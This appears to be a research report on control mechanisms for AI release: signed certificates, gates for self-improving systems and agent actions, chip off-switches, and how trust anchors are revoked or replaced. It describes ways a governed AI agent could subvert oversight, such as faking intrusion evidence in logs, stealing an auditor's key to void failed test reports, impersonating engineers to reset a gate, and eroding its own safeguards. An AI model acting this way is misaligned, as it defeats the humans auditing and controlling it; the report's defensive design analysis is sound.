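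The decision comes from five scores between 0 and 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score has to reach a threshold set for the country and the type of use, so good auditability cannot make up for poor control. In safety-critical settings, the bottom of each score's confidence interval has to reach the threshold too, so a score of 82, give or take 5, would fail a threshold of 80.

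The proposal goes well beyond model signing, but it needs work before anybody could enforce it. Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm and then requires it to be high enough, which makes sense only if a higher score means less harm. The certificate has no version counter, so an older one would work until it expired or somebody revoked it. The revocation status inside a signed file is current only at the moment of signing. Saparning would publish later revocations separately, and the gate would have to look them up each time.

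### Approving changes to a running system

Because three people cannot sign every edit a self-improving system makes, a laboratory can let software approve routine changes, provided the system cannot alter the tests those changes must pass. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) describes a prototype built on this principle in July 2026. The developer writes the acceptance tests for each new capability before building it and reruns the earlier tests on every change. The system can tighten its own policy automatically, but a person must approve any change that loosens it.

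A separate gate approves a proposed improvement only if it strictly increases independently verified accuracy and passes adversarial testing. The gate ignores the model's confidence in its own answers and doesn't rely only on old tests. Every change must also be reversible in one step.

In one experiment, a small model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected a candidate that only raised the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. In a separate test, the system blocked all 432 attacks that used hidden instructions meant to make an agent take a harmful action. The checks added 0.021 milliseconds to a request that took about 270 milliseconds.

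Soni also enumerated all 72 combinations of inputs to a simplified model of the improvement gate and found no violation of its rules. To show that the checker could detect violations, Soni ran it on five deliberately broken versions, and it caught them all. Testing the checker this way is good practice for any gate. However, the enumeration does not cover the learned parts of the system, the accuracy result comes from one run, and Soni designed and graded all the tests. The rule on stricter policies also needs an exception for changes that affect audit access. These should need a person's approval as well, because a stricter policy could block the auditor's queries.

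A gate of this kind can approve a series of harmless-looking changes that together remove its protection. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents with four overlapping written safeguards against misusing another person's login. As long as one safeguard works, deleting another barely changes the measured harm. In one run, a gate that checked every risky task in its sample accepted three deletions in a row. The remaining safeguards kept misuse at 2.5% with the original model, but with a weaker model the agent misused credentials in 57.5% of runs.

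Stricter statistics solve only part of this. With a gate that accepted any improvement in the sample, five of six runs ended without adequate protection. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement kept all six runs protected, because the safeguard deletions had mostly passed the first gate by luck. But some safeguards do slow an agent down, and deleting one of these produces a real gain. In a second environment, where So and colleagues made one safeguard lower task success by 15 percentage points, all six runs stayed protected with samples of 20 tasks and all six lost protection with samples of 40, because the larger sample was better at detecting the benefit of removing the safeguard.

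*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses the risk that useless edits will pass by chance over a long series. A test with a 5% error rate will pass about five of every 100 useless changes. The proposed gate instead divides a fixed error allowance among all future edits. For example, it could allow a 2.5% error on the first edit, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This limits false improvements, but it would not protect a safeguard if removing it really improved measured performance.

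In a study by So and colleagues, two rules preserved the safeguards. The gate can forbid any edit to the safety text, or it can retest each new version with one safeguard removed at a time. Their result also suggests that the certificate's digest should cover the prompts, the rules and the model together, so that switching to a cheaper model requires a new approval.

### Approving single actions

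An action often changes form between approval and execution. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to a merchant whose account appears only as an alias. One program approves the payment, and another, the adapter, looks up the bank account. An attacker who controls the adapter can insert their own account and sign the result. The signature is valid, so a gate that checks only signatures will let the payment through to the attacker.

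The CONTINUITY system accepts each key only for a fixed role. The adapter's key can sign the adapter's output but cannot start a request or grant permission. To change the alias into an account number, the adapter also needs a trusted directory's signed statement that the two match. The verifier checks the whole chain from the original grant and issues a permit for that exact action. Just before execution, the final gate confirms that the permit matches the caller and the action, that nobody has revoked the grant or changed the policy, and that the permit is unexpired and unused.

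Zheng and Yang tested a prototype with 2,560 simulated attacks of 32 types in four settings, including payments and email. No attack caused a harmful effect, and all 700 legitimate tasks went through. They also compared incomplete designs. The best of these checked the request at the start and the permit at the end but not the steps between, and it let through 65.6% of the attacks.

They also removed one check at a time from the full system and counted how many of the 128 combinations of attack type and setting then succeeded.

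| Check removed | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Source of each value in the request | 24 |
| Authority of the original grant | 16 |
| Protection against replay | 8 |
| Fixed role for each key | 4 |
| Recheck for revocation before execution | 4 |
| Ban on increasing authority along the way | 0 |

Other checks happened to stop the same attacks, so the last result does not mean that check is useless. The counts also depend on which attacks Zheng and Yang included. The two, who founded a security company, wrote both the attacks and the defences, and no language model took part. They describe the results as a test of whether the system follows its own rules, and warn against reading them as a real-world attack rate.

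Role limits reduce the damage from a stolen ordinary key much more than from a stolen root key. A thief with the adapter's key can misuse only that step, but a thief with the key that issues grants can authorise almost anything. The example laboratory can apply the same limits by listing a role beside each public key, so that the auditor's key can sign reports but not releases, and a release key cannot approve a new gate.

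Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, studies approvals given well before the action. An issuer signs a single-use pass for an exact request, such as uploading a given file to a given place. At execution, the gate rebuilds the request from what the agent is about to send, compares it with the pass, and marks the pass's nonce as used in the same database transaction that records the decision.

In 4,800 uploads to Microsoft's cloud, 95% of the final checks finished within about 10 to 11 milliseconds when the pass was ready, compared with 25 to 334 milliseconds when the system had to request one. Early approval increased total time because the prepared requests waited, and with one upload at a time the average total rose from 0.05 to 4.3 seconds. Early approval is therefore useful mainly for actions that have to wait anyway, such as a scheduled publication.

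It also leaves more time for the facts behind the approval to change. Wang points out that a pass may match the gate's copy of a policy even when both are out of date. If two gates in different regions keep separate records of used nonces, each will accept a copy of the same pass, so an agent could make one approved payment twice. The laboratory can prevent this by naming a single gate in each pass or having all gates share one record.

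### Release authority in chips

Someone who steals the weights or the servers can run the model without the software gate. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting release authority in the AI chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some operation that the chip needs. A block starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit. A valid licence increases the allowance, and each operation reduces it by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

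The chip is designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission, because a shutdown signal can't reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded room. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip.

The wired-in key is a fixed anchor, so a thief with the private key could license every chip indefinitely, and if the authoriser lost every copy, every chip would stop for good. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. The main design uses ECDSA, which is a poor choice for permanent hardware after the warnings of December 2026. Petrie also recommends using other algorithms in some blocks, including quantum-resistant ones, and ideally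 building a few blocks that use no cryptography. An attacker who broke ECDSA would then still have to defeat the blocks that don't rely on it.

An off-switch controls whether a chip can compute but not which model it runs. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a licence closer to the release certificate, specifying a model's identity, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. The chip could check the licence offline. It cannot determine whether the model has caused harm, so people have to decide that before renewing the licence. The paper notes that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority, which is why governments and companies disagree about who should hold it.

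Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea in work for the British research agency ARIA. A second processor would monitor the AI chip and check its work against the rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), this processor could be small enough to inspect and publish as open source. It would need a reliable clock, because otherwise the owner could extend a time-limited licence by turning the clock back.

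*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a chip down when an authority is worried but not certain. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, restricting parts of the chip's memory system cut performance by up to 80%. The slowdown gives the authority time to investigate and disrupts other programs on the chip less than a shutdown would. But an operator with five times as many chips could make up for an 80% cut, so throttling works only if the authority can reach most of the chips.

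| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | Design | Stop a chip that has no current licence |
| Flexible guarantees | Design | Enforce rules about what a chip computes |
| Throttling through the memory system | Simulation | Slows AI work without stopping the chip |
| Intel On Demand | Commercial product | Unlocks processor features that a customer has paid for |
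| NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence | In use | Reports which chips a data centre has and where they are |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated off-switches, hardware-enforced licences and flexible guarantees as still needing research and development. A requirement that several parties sign before a large training run can start was more speculative and had no prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering of computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can sell chips that enforce licences, but Intel built it to charge for features, not to withstand attacks by a government with a laboratory.

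The systems in use locate chips but do not control them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that NVIDIA will require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that congressional leaders have approved including the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, in the annual defence bill, but that it is not yet law. The Act would not allow anyone to switch a chip off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

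Even if that bill passes, it will take years to have much effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in data centres would remain outside any licensing system for a long time. A laboratory buying chips today has to check release certificates in its own gate, which it can protect with the secure boot and attestation already in its servers.

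## Who may revoke an anchor

Suppose a security engineer at the example laboratory finds signs, but no proof, that an intruder has copied the private half of the root key. Whoever has the power to revoke that key could err either way. Revoking a sound anchor would cut the gates' link to the key holders and the auditor, while keeping a compromised one would let the thief go on signing lists that name accomplices.

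Any power that reduces the risk of keeping a stolen key also makes it easier to remove a good one. A laboratory can shorten the compromise window by accepting weaker evidence of theft, such as a report from one engineer instead of three. But an attacker then needs to fool, bribe or impersonate only one engineer to get the anchor removed. A laboratory that never revokes anything avoids removing sound anchors but keeps every stolen key, as the owners of fixed anchors have to.

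For an honest decision-maker, the right amount of evidence depends on what each error would cost. Let p be the probability that a thief has the key, c the cost of keeping a compromised anchor, and w the cost of wrongly removing a sound one. Revocation is the better choice when pc > (1 − p)w, which is the same as

p > w / (w + c)

If wrongly revoking an anchor and wrongly keeping it would do equal harm, the laboratory should revoke it once theft is more likely than not. But an agent that can edit security logs can also fake signs of a break-in, so the laboratory should estimate p, the probability of theft, from evidence the governed system cannot tamper with.

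### Why a stolen key cannot authorise its own replacement

The obvious way to recover from a theft is for the owner to sign a message that replaces the stolen key with a new one. This fails for a simple reason:

1. The gate accepts a replacement message only if key K signed it.
2. A thief has a copy of K.
3. Nothing else that reaches the gate lets it tell the owner from the thief.
4. Therefore, the thief can send any replacement message that the owner can send, and the gate will accept it.

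No rule about timing solves this problem. If the gate accepts the first replacement it receives, the thief has the advantage of knowing about the theft before the owner does. If it accepts the latest, the owner and the thief can overwrite each other's keys indefinitely. If it refuses all replacements once two of them conflict, the thief can lock the owner out by sending a conflicting one.

The same problem arises when an attacker takes over an institution instead of copying its key. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a registry of AI agents and tools in which a central service, Root, signs every accepted record. A committee votes on which organisations may register agents or run directories, but it does not vote on replacing Root's own key. Xu acknowledges that cryptography alone cannot distinguish a stolen Root key, or a captured committee, from the legitimate one.

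To recover, the owner needs something the thief lacks. This could be a second key kept somewhere else, or physical presence, if the gate accepts a new root key only while somebody holds down a button on the machine. It could also be an outside record of the order of events, such as a witnessed log showing that the owner named a successor key before the theft. A log of what happened after the theft is less useful, since the thief's message may predate the owner's.

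Whatever means of revocation the laboratory chooses becomes part of the real anchor. If a second key can replace the root key, a thief who steals only the second key can take over every gate. If the gate relies on a button in the server room, the anchor includes everyone who can get into that room. A laboratory might keep its root key in a vault and still let a cloud provider's help desk reset the gate after a phone call. Its anchor would then be the help desk, and an agent that could imitate an engineer's voice might be able to get the gate reset.

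A recovery key can still be worth adding as another input. The root key signs a new list whenever a key holder leaves, and each use exposes it a little, while a recovery key can stay in a safe for years. The laboratory has to include the recovery key, the safe and the people who can open it when it calculates reach.

### A message that can only destroy a key

A message that ends trust in K without naming a successor seems to be an exception, because the thief could use it only to destroy the stolen key. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes an identity system with such a message. The system is meant for places without a reliable network, so a verifier uses only the signed statements it already has. Each identity contains a hash of its public key, so the verifier can match the two without looking anything up.

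An identity in Vouchsafe can make a claim, endorse another statement, withdraw one of its own earlier statements, or issue a burn token, which ends the identity. No identity can burn another, and no later message can undo a burn. Before working out who is authorised to do what, a verifier looks for valid burn tokens and discards everything else that a burned identity has signed.

The owner and the thief hold the same key, so either can issue the burn token. Kuri points out that a thief who does so also loses the use of the stolen key. That would deter a thief who wants to forge approvals, but not an attacker who wants to remove the anchor, as the governed system might. If the example laboratory's gates fail closed, burning the root key stops all new releases. The attacker gains little at first, but the laboratory will be under pressure to install a new anchor quickly, and its staff may take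 shortcuts that an attacker can exploit. If the gates instead fall back to running without an anchor, a single burn token removes the laboratory's release authority.

Burn tokens therefore do not refute the argument about replacement. Vouchsafe offers no way to recover a burned identity, and Kuri leaves key rotation and succession to whoever builds on the system. After burning the root key, the laboratory would have to deliver a new one to every gate by some other route, and that route would be the extra input.

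A burn also takes effect only at verifiers that receive the token. An attacker who controls the network can withhold it so that verifiers continue to trust the key. Kuri shows that withholding a token cannot by itself create new permissions, only prolong old ones. This guarantee offers little protection after a theft, since the thief can sign new permissions that verifiers will accept until the token reaches them.

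### Separate rules for audit and release

A burn token voids everything the key has ever signed, including statements signed long before the key was stolen. This would be a bad rule for the auditor's key, because a thief could invalidate years of test reports with one message. An agent trying to hide a failed test would have a reason to steal the key just to do that.

Pausing release also does much less harm than pausing audit. A laboratory that delays a model for a week can release it the week after, but if nobody records what its agents did that week, the laboratory may never find out. The suspicion that led it to consider a pause is also a reason to keep recording.

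The formula above gives very different thresholds for the two rules. Suppose that leaving a stolen release key in service would do 100 units of harm and that pausing releases under a sound key would do 1. The laboratory should then pause releases as soon as the probability of theft exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. For the key that signs the log, suppose that keeping a stolen one would do 5 units of harm, because other evidence limits the damage, and that shutting down a sound log would do 50. The laboratory should then stop the log only if the probability of theft exceeds 50/55, or about 91%. If it used a single threshold of 50%, it would pause releases far too late and stop the log too early.

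Xu's registry comes close to this split. Services should refuse sensitive actions when their information about who is authorised is missing or too old, while the operator has to keep accepted records and their proofs in durable storage. Xu wrote these rules for ordinary outages, not for a theft, so they support separate treatment only indirectly.

A log whose key may have been stolen is still useful if readers know about the suspected theft. The laboratory can mark the entry at which the suspicion began, compare later entries with receipts from outside services, and add witnesses whose machines its agents have never maintained. Readers should require the new witnesses' signatures as well as the old ones. If the laboratory added witnesses without raising the number of signatures required, two conflicting histories could each collect enough.

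If the auditor's key is in doubt, releases should stop as well, because the gate relies on the auditor's report. The audit need not stop when only a release key is in doubt.

One workable set of rules for the example laboratory would be:

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Hold new releases for a few days | The laboratory, the auditor or the regulator, acting alone |
| Extend the hold | Any two of them |
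| Replace the root key | Any two of them, with a key that the thief is unlikely to have |
| Add a witness | Any one of them, if readers then require more signatures |
| Remove a witness or the auditor's key | Everyone except the party facing removal |

If one party can place a hold alone, it may abuse that power, so the hold should expire automatically. Repeated false alarms could also tempt engineers to build a bypass, which would then be the easiest way to attack the gate. The laboratory could allow urgent releases during a hold, such as a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, if each of the three organisations signs. Shutting a model down should not require anyone's approval.

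### The laboratory, and Anthropic's pause

A laboratory is the natural choice to revoke its own anchor because it knows where its keys are, is likely to notice a theft first, and can act within minutes without proving anything to anyone. But it loses money while releases are on hold, and in the example its agents maintain many of the systems that would carry out a revocation.

Leaving the power with the laboratory lets it act quickly and early, as Anthropic's pause of November 2026 shows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained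 model to research future ones. No security incident had forced Anthropic to pause, whereas a regulator would probably have needed one before it could act.

The release hold lasts until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse, and the training delay will continue past January if the company is not satisfied with its progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfied. Outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see when training starts. The 14-day wait exempts safety work, and the company itself decides which work is safety and which is capabilities.

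Tech Trenches also mentions that Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of October 26, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk is a reason to believe the delay happened, but it would not stop Anthropic from ending the pause tomorrow, because doing so would not require a false statement.

Anthropic can therefore lift the pause that binds it. It could make the pause firmer by publishing the misuse-detection target in advance, having an outside evaluator measure progress, and programming its gate to require the evaluator's signature before the next release. Anthropic would still own the servers and could install a different gate, but attestation would let the evaluator detect the change. Only a law or a contract could penalize Anthropic for lifting the pause.

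Karpf (2026) made a similar point in September in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to earlier proposals in which Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf argues that bank regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. Amodei does not claim that voluntary action is enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

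### Chip vendors and the dispute over kill switches

Verifiers accept attestations because they trust the chip vendor's certificates, so the vendor can already revoke that trust by withdrawing the certificates when it learns of a flaw. The vendor knows the hardware better than anyone and can reach every customer with one announcement.

A vendor has an incentive not to withdraw trust from its own processor, because doing so admits that the product is defective. AMD saw no need for action even after researchers extracted the Milan root seed. An auditor should not have to wait for the vendor to act. In the example laboratory, the auditor can refuse attestations from Milan processors if the contract allows it.

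A power to switch chips off is more controversial. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post that chips should have no kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them and owners could not remove them. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and NVIDIA denied that its products contained backdoors. Foreign customers have good reason to care about kill switches, because a government that can give orders to the vendor may be able to shut down their data centres.

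Reber's argument is strongest against chips that stop when they receive a signed command. Anyone who stole the signing key could shut down every such chip, which would amount to removing a sound anchor on a very large scale. Petrie's embedded off-switches depend on regular licences, so a thief with the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running but could not directly stop anyone else's. Customers would still depend on the authoriser, because anyone who could prevent it from signing licences, including its own government, could cause a shutdown.

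The Chip Security Act, the bill at the centre of the current debate in the United States, does not require either mechanism. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the version introduced in May 2025. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require location verification on the covered chips before companies export them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the distance d to the chip satisfies

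d ≤ 300,000 km × t / 2

If the chip itself replies within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km from the server. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's private key could have another machine near the server reply instead, so this check also depends on an anchor, the private key.

The bill is not a kill-switch law, but opponents can reasonably worry about what might follow it. The bill also tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and Foster's planned licensing bill would go further.

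The Chip Security Act is close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and the Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval on December 3 that congressional leaders needed to include the Act and two other chip export bills in the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

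The White House had not endorsed the three bills by November 11, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A veto still looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicts in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending.

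### Regulators, mixed quorums and several states

A regulator does not profit from a release and can fine a company that ignores it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a proposal backed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The proposal would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

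Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that the regulator would then be the single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The objection is sound, though Le Pogam has a commercial interest in lighter rules. Orban (2026) argues in *Civilizational Metamaterials* that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than a trustworthy one with weak cryptography, because its valid signatures give false assurance.

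A corrupt regulator that can only place holds could delay a company's models for political reasons, but it could not approve a dangerous one. If it can replace the root key by itself, it could do both. A regulator should therefore be able to stop a release on its own but should need someone else's signature to change the anchor.

It also needs good evidence. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that would be hard for a determined company to game.

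A mixed quorum spreads the power to revoke across organisations that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Orban recommends combining anchors in this way and lists how several kinds fail. Groups that decide by consensus can collude, for example, and competing auditors can form a cartel. The example laboratory could divide five revocation keys in the same way as the release keys, with two for the company, two for the auditor and one for the regulator, and require three signatures to replace the root key. If the company refused to give up a compromised root key, the auditor and the regulator could replace it together.

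Quorums are slow, and a thief can use the stolen key while the members argue, so any one member should be able to place a short hold. Control over membership is a less obvious weakness. If the company can dismiss its auditor and pass the auditor's two keys to a more agreeable one, it effectively controls four of the five keys. The existing members should have to approve any change to the group by the same vote needed to replace the root key, and the outgoing auditor should take part in that vote.

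Several states could jointly hold the power to revoke an anchor, which would suit an agreement that has to bind companies in rival countries. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a gate whose anchor the other can replace. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks of AI very small would take a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so it would probably need international coordination. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, no single country's regulator can hold the final power to revoke the anchor.

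The main objection is that powerful states can withdraw. Orban calls this great-power defection and considers it the characteristic failure of treaty bodies. The voting rule is also hard to settle. If replacing an anchor requires unanimity, one state can block the replacement of a compromised key that benefits its own companies. If a majority is enough, the others can revoke an anchor that one state depends on, and few governments would accept that for their most important data centres. A state can also seize the servers on its territory and install its own gates. Shared keys would not prevent this, but other states could detect it through attestation and inspections.

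A laboratory can set up a mixed quorum by contract, without waiting for a treaty. It would need a regulator willing to hold a key, or another independent body to hold it until a regulator is willing. The technical task is harder, because the gate has to accept the quorum's new root key while refusing any new root key that a thief has signed with the stolen old one.

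## Designs for an anchor that can be replaced

A stolen key cannot safely authorise its own replacement, so a gate with a replaceable anchor has to check something the thief does not have. Engineers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for software updates and the internet's naming system. The example laboratory can compare six of them on how each would handle five cases: a planned rotation, one stolen key, a stolen quorum (enough keys to approve a change), lost keys, and an operator who wants to remove the auditor.

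### A contingency key

The simplest design adds a second key that nobody uses until the first one fails. *Trust Anchor Management Protocol (TAMP)* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) specifies this design for devices that check signatures. The device's highest anchor can have two public keys. The device uses the operational key to check everyday messages, such as those that add or remove other keys. It uses the contingency key to check only one kind of message, which replaces the highest anchor and therefore both keys. The holder of the contingency key should use it only once, and that use retires it.

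The device stores the contingency public key in encrypted form. The replacement message includes the decryption key, so the device can decrypt the public key, check the signature and install the new pair. Until then, an attacker who can compute private keys from public ones has no contingency public key to work from. If the gate also supports a second signature algorithm, the contingency key could use it, and the laboratory could then recover from a broken algorithm as well as a stolen key.

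For a planned rotation, the laboratory signs the replacement with the operational key. If it has lost that key, it takes the contingency key out of the safe. Theft is harder, because the thief can also use the operational key to replace the anchor. Any gate that accepts the thief's two new keys no longer accepts the laboratory's contingency key, so the laboratory recovers only the gates that its own message reaches first. Housley and colleagues therefore call the contingency key only "a potential way to recover". The laboratory could build gates that accept a replacement only from the contingency key, but this departs from the standard and requires opening the safe for every rotation. If a thief has both keys, someone has to repair each gate by hand.

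The standard gives the auditor little protection. It places no constraints on the highest anchor, and one field in the replacement message deletes every other key the device trusts. If the laboratory's management holds the operational key, it can remove the auditor with a single message.

### Old and new quorums

The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software safely, divides this power among several people. Its root file lists the keys for every role, including the root role itself, and the number of signatures that each role needs. Each root file has a version number and an expiry date. A gate that trusts version N would update as follows:

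1. It tries to download version N + 1. If there is none, it goes to step 5.
2. It counts signatures from different keys. The new file needs enough from the keys in version N to meet version N's threshold, and enough from its own keys to meet its own threshold.
3. It checks that the version number is exactly N + 1.
4. It stores the new file as the trusted one and returns to step 1.
5. It checks that the latest file has not expired, and stops if it has.

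If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then version 2 needs signatures from at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones. The old signatures authorize the change, and the new ones show that somebody holds the new keys, so a copying mistake cannot lock everyone out. A gate that has been in storage for two years can update one version at a time.

Suppose the example laboratory uses its mixed quorum, with two keys for the company, two for the auditor, one for the regulator, and a threshold of three. A thief who copies two keys cannot change the root file, and the owners can sign a new one that removes both keys. They can still use the copied keys to sign it. If the owners lose keys, they can collect fewer signatures, but they can lose two and still reach the threshold. Stealing a security module counts as both a theft and a loss, because the owners no longer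 have the key inside it.

The company can remove the auditor only with the regulator's signature. The same three signatures could also lower the threshold or give all five keys to the company, so the regulator should read the whole new file, not just the auditor's entry.

The design has no remedy for a stolen quorum. The Update Framework tells owners to replace the root keys by some route outside the update system, and to assume that attackers have already taken over the affected machines. Jianming Xu (2023), in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, described what happens if a thief signs version 4 and cars accept it. The cars will not download the owner's version 4 because they already have one, and they will reject the owner's version 5 because the thief's keys have not signed it, so the manufacturer has to recall them.

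Xu proposed that the cars erase their root files and start again from version 1. Justin Cappos, whose research led to the framework, replied that this would bring back keys the owner may have retired because they were weak. Anyone who could forge signatures with those early keys could then attack every car. Cappos had not heard of a real theft of this kind. Most organisations that use the framework have about five root keys, require two or three signatures, and use the keys about every six months, mainly to check that none is missing.

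### Hashes of the next keys

KERI, a system for managing digital identities, lets an owner recover even after a thief has stolen all the keys in current use. Trust Over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) divides authority between signing keys, which sign ordinary messages, and rotation keys, which can only change the keys. The owner publishes the signing keys but only the hashes of the rotation keys. With one key of each kind, the event that starts stage j contains

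Kⱼ and cⱼ = H(Kⱼ₊₁)

where Kⱼ is the current public signing key and cⱼ is the commitment to the next one. To rotate, the owner reveals Kⱼ₊₁ and signs a new event with its private half. The gate accepts the event if the hash of the revealed key equals cⱼ and the signature is valid. The new event also contains H(Kⱼ₊₂), which prepares the following rotation.

Someone who steals the private half of Kⱼ can sign ordinary messages but cannot rotate the key, because that would require finding a different key with the hash cⱼ, and nobody knows how to do that. The owner can rotate without the old key, so losing it does no lasting harm. The hash also hides the next public key from anyone who can break the signature algorithm, much as encryption hides a contingency key.

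With several keys, each stage has one threshold for the signing keys and another for the rotation keys. The rotation keys are the weak point because a thief who gets enough of them controls the anchor, and an owner who loses too many can never replace the signing keys, even after someone steals them. A rotation has to reveal only enough rotation keys to meet their threshold, so the owner can keep the rest hidden as spares.

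The two kinds of key can also belong to different parties. The company could hold the signing key for everyday changes, such as replacing a key holder who leaves, while all three organisations hold rotation keys. But the company could then remove the auditor without a rotation, by signing a list of recognised keys that omits it. The laboratory should therefore allow changes to the auditor's entry only through a rotation.

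Hashes create another risk for the auditor, because nobody can tell from a hash who holds the key behind it. The company could submit a hash of its own key and label it as the regulator's. Before anyone signs a new event, each organisation should confirm that its own hashes are in it.

### A waiting period

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Many DNS servers, called resolvers, check signatures on the answers they receive, and no central administrator could update all of their anchors. StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, specified how resolvers can replace anchors by themselves. Three rules do most of the work:

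- An existing anchor signs a set of keys that includes a new one. The resolver trusts the new key only after a wait of at least 30 days, and only if it then sees the key again in a validly signed set.
- A validly signed set without the new key cancels the wait. So does the revocation of every key that vouched for the new one.
- Only a key's own signature can revoke it. Revocation takes effect as soon as the resolver sees it, and it is permanent.

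Because of the third rule, a thief with one key cannot remove the others.

Suppose the laboratory's gates follow these rules with an active key A and a stand-by key B kept in a safe. A thief copies A and proposes a new key, C, on day 0. The laboratory notices on day 9 and publishes a set that revokes A, omits C and adds a new key, D. It signs this set with both A and B. A gate that receives the set immediately stops trusting A and cancels C, and the laboratory continues with B. D becomes valid on day 39.

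The gates also need time to receive the message. If the waiting period is H days, the laboratory notices on day d, and each gate checks for new sets at least every q days, then the laboratory is sure to cancel C in time when

d + q < H

StJohns allows a resolver up to 15 days between checks. At that interval, the last gate would cancel C by day 24, six days before C could become valid. The laboratory has to notice the thief within 15 days if gates check every 15 days, but it has almost 30 days if they check hourly. The formula assumes that the message gets through, but a thief who controls a gate's network connection can keep showing that gate sets signed with A until C becomes valid.

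Without B, the wait hinders the laboratory. If it revokes A, the gates have no anchor left. If it keeps A and proposes D on day 9, it must wait until day 39, and the thief can cancel D at any time by signing a set without it. The laboratory can cancel C in the same way, so neither side can get a new key accepted while the other's messages keep arriving.

A shorter wait does not solve this. With a seven-day wait, D would be ready on day 16, but C would have become valid on day 7, two days before anyone noticed. A longer wait gives the owners more time to notice but delays their own replacement by the same amount. They can avoid this trade-off only with a second route that the gates already trust, such as the stand-by key.

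Even then, the wait does not stop the thief from signing with A from day 0 until each gate receives the revocation. If the thief took the only copy of A, the laboratory cannot revoke it. B is the only trusted key until D becomes valid, so a second theft in those 30 days could be very damaging. A third key would reduce this risk. StJohns notes that the owners can recover as long as one key is safe, but must update every resolver by hand if a thief has them all.

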